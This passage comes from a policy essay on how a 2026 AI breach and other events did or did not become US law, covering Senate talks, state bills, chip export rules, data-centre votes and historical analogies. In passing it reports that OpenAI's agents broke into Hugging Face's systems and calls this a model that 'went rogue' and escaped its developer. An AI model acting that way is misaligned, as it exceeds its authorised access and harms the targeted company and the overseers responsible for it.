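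Most of this is at levels 1 and 2. Lehane did write that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress, but he did not propose giving the US government a specific power to block a model. Anthropic had gone further in June. While objecting to the order against its own models, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

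Lehane also said that the requirements should apply only to the few companies with the most capable models and should not be used to restrict open-weight models. He argued that these limits would spare small developers. They would also leave OpenAI under one federal standard that it had helped to write.

OpenAI's critics focused more on its conduct than its proposals. On the day of Lehane's statement, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to the company about the outside review of the breach. His letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms on which METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research could examine what happened. The two organisations reportedly got data on only one week of the agents' activity. If so, that is a reason critics might want a law specifying what independent assessors can see. J. B.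 Branch of Public Citizen responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that voluntary pauses were not enough and that members of Congress kept stating their concerns without passing safeguards.

### The Senate bill

The best chance of a federal law in 2026 was the talks among three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. They seemed close to success on 10 September, when Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that they might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a "rocky road ahead".

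What is known about the bill comes mostly from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists. It had three main parts, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*:

- Developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care", meaning that they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
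- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Lawyers call such a provision preemption.

A second report, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The duty of care and the audits would be at level 2, and the power to block a release would be at level 3. That power would give a firmer legal basis to what Commerce had improvised in June.

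The negotiators did not agree on which dangers the bill should cover. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those would not have covered a cyberattack like the Hugging Face breach. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist with cyberattacks as well as weapons. This is an early example of the problem with the fourth premise, that alarm about one kind of event can produce a law about another.

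They also disagreed about testing. Klobuchar said that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models, and Cantwell said that meaningful legislation would have to require tests by government scientists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the dispute as one over who would run the tests. The answer would largely decide how strict the law was, because a power to block unsafe models is of little use if the regulator has to rely on the developer's own evidence that they are safe.

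The new bill included an older aim, the preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 Cruz had championed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published on 4 June, would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption gave opponents of state regulation a reason to support a federal law, but supporters of regulation would have to give up existing state rules for a federal power that might go unused.

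Trump also seemed unlikely to sign a new law, since he said on 14 September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Congress had little time to pass one, as the House planned to meet for only one week before the election on 3 November, and the Senate for three. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee vote on the issue, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

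The talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said any vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, when the outgoing Congress meets after an election. The negotiators no longer had a common text. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks in early October. On the same day, it reports, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

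### State and European rules

State legislators moved faster than Congress. By 9 September California's legislature had passed four AI bills that OpenAI supported, and they were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. One, SB 813, would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Another, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. As Lehane describes them, both bills regulate the people who check AI systems but do not require developers to undergo checks. They would make a level 2 law easier to enforce later, much as the 1996 list of dangerous germs made the Bioterrorism Act easier to write.

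The other two bills have less to do with frontier models. SB 1119 concerns chatbots used by children and teenagers, and AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. That screening could reduce the danger of an AI-designed pathogen without restricting AI.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities, not to the breach. He urged states to adopt similar rules until Congress acted, an approach he called "reverse federalism". He listed laws or bills that OpenAI had supported in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. The Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing at least some laws of this kind.

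The European Union already had stronger powers on paper than those the Senate was discussing. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026, including by having a model restricted or withdrawn. That start date fell less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission, so the Commission's new powers could easily be mistaken for a response to the breach.

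### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. AI was a prominent campaign issue, but loss of control was not the main concern. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. It expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

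*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the news site Transformer, argues that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, and the article describes strong AI legislation as now much more likely. Politicians may learn from those results that supporting safety rules carries little political risk, even if few people voted on the issue.

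Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will expire in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, wanted broader testing than Cruz did. The new majority will still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto.

### How much attention became law

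The table lists the main American measures and proposals in the order in which they appeared.

| Date | Measure | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order inviting developers to share models before release | 0 | Signed |
| 12 June | Licence requirement that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | 3 | Lifted on 30 June |
| 3 August to 10 September | Letters to OpenAI, requests for hearings and a Senate investigation | 0 | Some answers, but not the records Casar wanted |
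| 10 August | Sanders's request for a pause | 0, or 5 if Congress required it | No law |
| By 9 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Groundwork for 2 | Passed by the legislature |
| September | Duty of care and government audits in the Senate draft | 2 | Stalled |
| September | Power to block models in the Senate draft | 3 | Stalled |
| September | Push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI | 5 | No law |

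The third premise, that attention becomes binding law, had therefore not held at the federal level by the election. The strictest measure, the June export order, came before the breach and concerned only the possible misuse of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration does not appear to have used the same power against OpenAI afterwards, even though OpenAI's models had actually broken into another company's systems. This may be because export law restricts foreign access to technology, so it is poorly suited to a model that escapes from its own developer. Officials may also have thought that OpenAI was cooperating.

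Congress was slower than it had been in 2001. Seventy days passed between OpenAI's admission and the end of the Senate talks. In the same length of time after 11 September, Congress enacted both the PATRIOT Act and a law on airport security. But those attacks killed thousands of people and the breach killed nobody, so a fairer comparison is the Exxon Valdez spill, after which Congress took more than a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act. By Birkland's two-year standard, nobody can conclude before July 2028 that the breach produced no federal law.

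The distinction between an agenda window and a decision window describes the autumn fairly well. The agenda window opened. The Senate majority leader said publicly that Congress could put guardrails on the gravest threats, and a bill with a level 3 power was being seriously negotiated. The decision window did not open, because the politicians willing to act had no agreed text, little time and a president who saw no need for a law. Øvald's observation that the first window often produces only a commitment to act would have been a good forecast.

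It is hard to say how much of even this progress came from the incidents. The House draft of June shows that legislators were working on frontier AI before the breach, and the government had been concerned about hacking since the spring. The breach clearly caused the letters to OpenAI and probably made it easier to propose a power to block models. But the most hopeful reports about the Senate talks came in the two days after Coxon resigned, when several prominent researchers were issuing warnings. On 14 September, shares in AI companies fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest called for slower development. If those warnings mattered most, an incident may be less necessary than the focusing-event argument assumes. But without the summer's failures, the researchers might have been less willing to speak or less widely believed.

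Industry's change of position also had mixed effects. OpenAI's support made it harder for opponents to argue that safety rules would ruin American AI, but the company preferred measures below level 3. The companies' support may not last, since they also favoured regulation in 2023 and became less supportive when the politics changed.

The election made a law harder to pass in the autumn by shortening the legislative calendar, but it may help one pass in 2027. Yet a majority that won partly because of fears about jobs, electricity bills and children could satisfy its voters without regulating the training or release of frontier models. The June order also left members of both parties, and Anthropic itself, wanting clear rules for the power to block models, which the government had already used. This advantage for supporters of such a law doesn't depend on public alarm. Some legislators might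 vote for it to restrain the government and others to restrain AI companies. Supporters would still have to either persuade Trump to sign it or attach it to a bill that he could not easily refuse.

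## What helps and what hinders limits on compute and deployment

A law that follows an AI incident does not have to restrict AI. Legislators could instead pay for stronger cyber defences, subsidise chips and power stations, or help American developers stay ahead of China. After the anthrax letters, Congress licensed the laboratories that held dangerous germs but also paid for many more such laboratories. The argument's fourth premise holds only if the new law or order restricts frontier AI itself.

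### Government control without a slowdown

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a US government takeover of frontier AI is almost inevitable, because states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. Security officials will ask whether somebody could remove a model's safeguards, copy its abilities by questioning it, or steal its weights. Developers can only reply that this is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy frightened politicians. Leicht expects officials to respond to each scare with an excessive restriction, then loosen it after complaints without ever fully removing it.

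The June order against Anthropic fits this pattern. The Commerce Department lifted the order, but Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access remained. Leicht adds that developers now comply with informal requests because they fear what officials might do otherwise. If the National Security Agency sees a model before release, it could delay the release just by taking longer to test it.

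A government can control who uses a model without limiting how fast companies build the next one. In Leicht's scenario, officials keep control partly by using the most advanced AI to monitor other developers and stay ahead of them, which requires more frontier development. The United States could therefore have a working level 3 power over releases and still be racing to train larger models.

A government's choice probably also depends on what an event seems to show. Rules for American companies are an obvious remedy if a model escapes from one of them, but the same rules look like giving up if a rival country takes the lead.

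### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it suggested that Soviet rockets could soon carry nuclear warheads to American cities, so it meets the part of Birkland's definition about revealing future harm. President Eisenhower tried to calm the public. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings in November. Within a year the government created the research agency now called DARPA, founded NASA, and enacted the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion for education, especially in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

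Much of this drew on older plans. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites. The US Army's rocket team, which had wanted to launch a satellite for years, got permission in November 1957 and succeeded on 31 January 1958. Supporters of federal aid to education had repeatedly failed in Congress, until a Senate aide, Stewart McClure, suggested presenting the aid as a defence measure.

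Congress could not restrict Soviet rockets by law, so the natural response was to build better American ones. Narrow limits came later, when a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit but let both countries keep their long-range missiles.

A Chinese breakthrough in AI would be unlikely to produce limits on American models, even if it frightened people badly. A smaller shock of this kind came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched a leading American one at an apparently much lower cost. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". American politicians mostly responded by calling for faster development at home and tighter limits on China's access to chips.

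### Which events federal AI documents cited

Before the current generation of AI, US agencies also tended to treat events as reasons to advance the technology. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 AI strategy documents that the federal government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled each relevant paragraph with the problems, solutions and events it mentioned.

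Schiff sorted the events into two groups. "Traditional" events concerned technical advances, games, military and geopolitical rivalry, adoption by industry or government, and expert concerns. "Transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters. Nearly 96% of the 274 references to events were to traditional ones. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, while only ten mentioned a transformative one. Fatal crashes of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition had already been in the news, but agencies rarely cited them.

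Schiff found ethical language in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as discussed innovation, but the specific proposals leaned towards research funding, access to data and a larger technical workforce. Even the proposals about trust often aimed to get more people to use AI.

Schiff coded everything alone, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have agreed with his coding. He also used a much looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, and he studied mostly executive agencies, which may be less inclined than legislators to dwell on scandals. The study describes how agencies behaved before 2021, and the 2026 letters to OpenAI show that politicians now readily cite AI failures. But the title of Trump's June 2026 order still combined security with the promotion of AI.

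### What makes compute controllable

A government that wanted to limit frontier training would probably start with compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large amounts of it, count it, and deny it to particular users, and its supply chain is very concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and its competitors design. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced type.

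Large data centres are also hard to hide. According to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $50 billion in bonds for a single project's equipment and improvements. Residents then gathered signatures to force a referendum.

Knowing where a chip goes after its sale is harder. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. One remedy is to make each chip respond to signals that reveal its rough location. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking rules in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according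 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so this is only Foster's account, though the company had little apparent reason to exaggerate its ability to comply with a rule it disliked.

### What weakens control over compute

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate is uncertain, and progress may be faster now that AI does some of the research. Suppose a government capped training at 10^26 operations because models above that level seemed dangerous. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, then two years later a developer could match the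 performance of a 10^26-operation model with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well below the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capabilities, and each reduction would make it apply to more and smaller companies.

Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. The government accepted the public release of Fable 5 partly because Anthropic ran filters that blocked dangerous requests. Leicht points out that this approach can't work for a model that anyone can download, because users can train the safeguards out of it. A limit on compute would not affect open models already released. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and an American power to block releases would not stop their developers from publishing them.

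In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition and tried to control its export. Programmers published the code anyway, some sued on free-speech grounds, and companies complained of losing customers to foreign rivals. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls. Leicht thinks frontier AI will be easier to control because it needs large data centres, huge investment and the government's goodwill. That seems right for training the largest models, but much less right for running a model that somebody has already released.

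### What a president could do without Congress

A US president could act quickly against some kinds of AI development and use. Leicht suggests that doubters read the export rules and the Defense Production Act and work out how soon a president could turn a private AI company into a quasi-governmental one. The table lists the most relevant laws.

| Law | What a president could order | Main limit |
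|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Licences before chips, model weights or technical data go to foreigners | Does not clearly cover models that Americans train and use at home |
| Arms Export Control Act, 1976 | The same for models placed on the list of military goods | Also concerns foreigners, and published code may have free-speech protection |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | A block on transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
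| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Reports from companies, priority for defence orders, and allocation of scarce materials | Meant to secure supplies for national defence, and most of it expires unless Congress renews it |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs. A president might also try to use the Act's allocation powers to redirect chips from commercial training to defence, but this would be a new use of the law, and companies would surely challenge it.

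No existing law clearly lets a president cap domestic training or order every developer to stop. Doing so by decree would probably be hard to defend under the Supreme Court's best-known ruling on emergency powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power.

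A lasting domestic licence for training would therefore need a statute, and so would a general power to block releases, such as the one in the stalled Senate bill. Congress would also have to fund the inspectors. A president can reach level 3 quickly through export law, at least against a company with foreign customers or staff, but levels 4 and 5 would have a very weak legal basis without Congress.

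### Who would lose from a limit

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg tally reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. If a government capped training, the companies could use some of the new capacity to run existing models, but they would have built much of it for growth that might not come. Their shareholders, lenders and suppliers would share the losses. Leicht argues that the government also depends on the leading developers, because their failure would hurt the stock market and the country's strategic position.

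OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). These users might hardly notice a limit on training at first, but they would notice the withdrawal of a popular model the same day. The armed forces would probably resist limits on both training and deployment unless exempted, since tens of thousands of American personnel already use AI for targeting.

Opponents of limits can also invoke China against almost any measure, even a local one. When New York paused large data centres in July 2026, technology companies and their supporters argued that such moves would help China in the AI race. The argument is strongest against a cap that applies to only one country. Concern about China can also support restrictions, and is the main reason Congress wants to stop China from buying American chips.

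### Public concern, support for limits and willingness to pay

Americans were worried about AI in late 2026. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In October's AP-NORC poll, only 8% of adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

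Fewer people support the strictest measures. Americans want to slow AI development and Britons support stricter regulation of testing, but that doesn't mean they support a licence on training compute, which most people have probably never heard of.

It is much less clear what people would give up for a limit. A respondent can say that AI is moving too fast without considering how a slowdown would affect pensions, jobs or medical research. A better poll would describe a particular cap and a likely downside, then ask whether people still supported the cap. Votes on data centres are more informative than most polls because they have consequences. But many voters expected data centres to raise their electricity bills, so they may have been trying to save money rather than agreeing to give something up.

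In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centres that needed more than 20 megawatts of power. It would have been the country's first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because the legislature would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had suffered from the closure of its mill.

### Chip export rules

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips without a disaster to prompt it. The Biden administration issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's launch, because it feared that the chips would strengthen China's military. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that China could still buy. In January 2025 it announced a plan to require licenses for chip exports to most of the world and to control the export of some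 model weights. The Trump administration scrapped that plan in May 2025 and later let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

Supporters of tighter rules then turned to Congress. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a measure called the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. Supporters tried again with three other bills. By mid-July 2026 there was a move to add them to the next defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms in early December:

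| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chip-making equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules |

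In November, allegations emerged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Legislators and advocates told Reuters that the scandal made Congress more likely to pass these chip bills (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Federal investigators were also examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Two analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, titled their piece *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026).

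*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the Commerce Department's new rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule took effect on 19 November without a vote in Congress. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many transactions with companies based in the United States. The law firm notes that some of these changes were generally expected, so the department had probably prepared part of the rule before the scandal.

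On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, although Congress still had to pass that bill. At a hearing that day, Senator Jim Banks complained that Huang now claimed to support restrictions that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting.

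These rules are strict, and for a Chinese developer a ban on buying chips comes close to level 4. But they don't limit what American developers may train, and could even leave more chips for them to buy. Chip tracking might still help a later government enforce a wider limit, since the government would already have the technology and some staff who knew how to use it. The bills would require tracking only for chips sent abroad.

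### State and local bans on data centres

Opponents of data centres have had the clearest success in limiting AI's physical growth. In 2026, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 13 November, and 46 of the results limited development, McCauley reports. Forty-one of the votes took place on 3 November, in ten states. A yes vote limited data centres in 28 of those measures and favoured them in 13, according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Forty of the 41 results went against data centres, so voters were not simply defaulting to yes or no.

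Of the 50 measures that Montminy covers for the year, 24 were bans or temporary pauses, ten were non-binding questions, nine concerned particular projects, and seven dealt with zoning or approval. Many used a threshold of 25 megawatts to target the largest sites. In September, 31 of the 38 measures counted by then had qualified through citizens' petitions, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026).

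The near-unanimous results can't be treated as a national poll, because people tend to organise petitions where opposition is already strong. Voters were also more concerned about their own towns than about dangerous AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports worries about energy bills, land use and local control.

State governments have been slower. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres by July, but New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of 14 July pauses new projects above 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials write rules on electricity, water and pollution. She signed it a week before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach,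 so the breach can't explain it. *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) notes that the state had not attracted the biggest data centres anyway. In Ohio, supporters of a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

A local ban mostly changes where a company builds its data centers. A developer turned away by one Ohio town can try another town or another state and still train the same model. Local bans would slow frontier AI only if enough places adopted them to make land and electricity scarce across the country.

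### Whether grievance does more than an incident

By a simple count, accumulated grievances about data centres achieved far more than the Hugging Face breach. Opponents of data centres won dozens of local votes and a statewide pause in 2026, while the breach had led to no federal law by the November elections. These grievances also last longer than alarm about an incident, because households get an electricity bill every month and each proposed data centre has an address, a developer and a planning meeting date.

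The comparison is not quite fair, because a local measure needs a majority in one town, while a federal law must pass both houses and survive a possible veto. Opponents of data centres also struggled when they needed a governor's approval or hundreds of thousands of signatures. Part of their success may therefore come from choosing places where it is easier to win, which Baumgartner and Jones would call venue shopping.

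Governments also respond to grievances about data centres with remedies specific to those grievances. New York combined its pause with plans to reconsider tax breaks for developers and make them help pay for grid upgrades. If such measures keep bills down, many opponents of data centres could reasonably drop their objections, and the companies could then train whatever models they liked. Safety advocates who join these campaigns may gain allies only for a while, because a rich company can afford what those allies want.

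The chip bills show how grievance and an event can work together. Distrust of China had grown for years, officials had several rounds of rules to build on, and the sponsors had lost once and returned with new versions. The scandal then made the bills politically riskier to oppose. It had little to do with what AI models can do, and it would probably have achieved much less if the bills had not already been written. Supporters of a cap on American training have no comparable history of rules and bills that nearly passed Congress.

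## Preparing for a policy window in advance

The chip bills moved quickly after the Nvidia scandal because their sponsors had already written them. Congress likewise drew on earlier bills for the PATRIOT Act, and Germany restored much of its 2002 nuclear phase-out law after Fukushima. But people remember successes like these and rarely count the drafts that went unused in a crisis. A better way to judge whether preparation helps is to look at which drafts or laws existed before an event, what they contributed to the response, and how strict the resulting policy was.

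### The Chernobyl conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and it gave no full account until late August. Yet five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a state to warn others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other sets out how states ask for and provide emergency help.

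In 1984 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance, and in 1985 it added voluntary guidelines on which accidents to report and what information to share. They did not stop the Soviet government from keeping quiet about Chernobyl in 1986. But they gave the government experts who met in Vienna that summer a starting point, and the experts finished draft treaties on both subjects in about four weeks.

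The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, argues that the treaties would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The agency employed nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. By comparison, governments needed nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea convention and 14 months for the treaty banning landmines. Both agreements required much more of states than a duty to warn their neighbours, so the comparison exaggerates the IAEA's effect. The point about membership is more convincing, because neither side in the Cold War would have readily attended a conference run by the other.

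An established agency is not enough, however. After Fukushima, the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. The World Health Organization existed long before COVID-19, but its members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. That agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined it.

The Chernobyl treaties were also undemanding. Warning other countries about an accident is at level 1 on the stringency scale, and neither treaty restricted how anyone built or ran a reactor. A binding treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994, and it didn't give international inspectors the power to close a plant. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that preparation speeds up lawmaking, but it doesn't show that the resulting laws will be strict.

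### What Three Mile Island left behind

Some preparation becomes useful only after a later accident. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It set standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, so each company faced pressure from the others. Three Mile Island led to no international treaty. But when plant operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after Chernobyl, they modeled it on the institute.

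In 1982, the IAEA also began sending teams to review the safety of individual plants at the host country's invitation. An AI incident that leads to no new law could still produce something similar, such as an inspection method that a later law makes compulsory. The benefit may be small, since both nuclear associations belong to the industry and neither can shut down a plant.

### The Montreal Protocol

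Early preparation had its strictest result in the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the industry lobbied successfully against wider limits. Meanwhile, the UN Environment Programme convened negotiations among governments, which adopted a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

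The framework treaty required no cuts, but it created a procedure for agreeing on them. In September 1987 governments used it to adopt the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out. The Option Space reports that the world has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The protocol began as a cap on a dangerous product, comparable to level 4, and ended close to level 5.

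The Option Space also credits DuPont, the largest producer, with having profitable substitutes ready, but DuPont had shelved its research around 1980, and in 1986 it said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. That prospect was still enough to make limits commercially bearable. How much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty is also uncertain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators set it aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole probably increased public pressure, but the treaty relied heavily on work that began years earlier.

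AI has no international body like the IAEA and no framework treaty that governments could tighten. Countries could negotiate such a framework before agreeing on any limits, as they did for ozone.

### Draft bills and their sponsors

Congress had several prepared proposals on AI by late 2026. The clearest example is Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), whose text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes it as new legislation released days after a model went rogue, so readers could easily assume that the breach inspired it.

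The bill had most of what advocates recommend, including a text, sponsors from both parties and the support of several AI safety groups. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to be able to shut their systems down. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year. But in December, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) listed kill switches among the subjects of bills still pending. Like the money-laundering bill before September 2001, the kill-switch bill lacked the backing of the people who decide what Congress votes on.

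Other drafts vary widely in stringency. A bipartisan draft from June would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $100 million a year and set up private audits, but no agency could veto a release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In September Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In November two House Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would include incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

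A broad coalition may have to settle for a weaker request. On 16 September, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The letter asked for binding government standards, independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. These are mostly level 2 measures, and the letter did not ask for a power to block models.

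### Triggers agreed in advance

Legislators can also specify in advance what evidence will trigger a restriction. After the stock market crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage. The breakers halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, and nobody had to argue about whether the situation was serious enough. This works because the share index is public and its value is undisputed.

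Declaring a public health emergency depends much more on judgement. Critics said the World Health Organization declared the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency far too late. Most proposed AI triggers also depend heavily on judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, notes that neither the SAFE AI Act outline nor a set of recommendations California published in November defines the emergency that would justify a shutdown.

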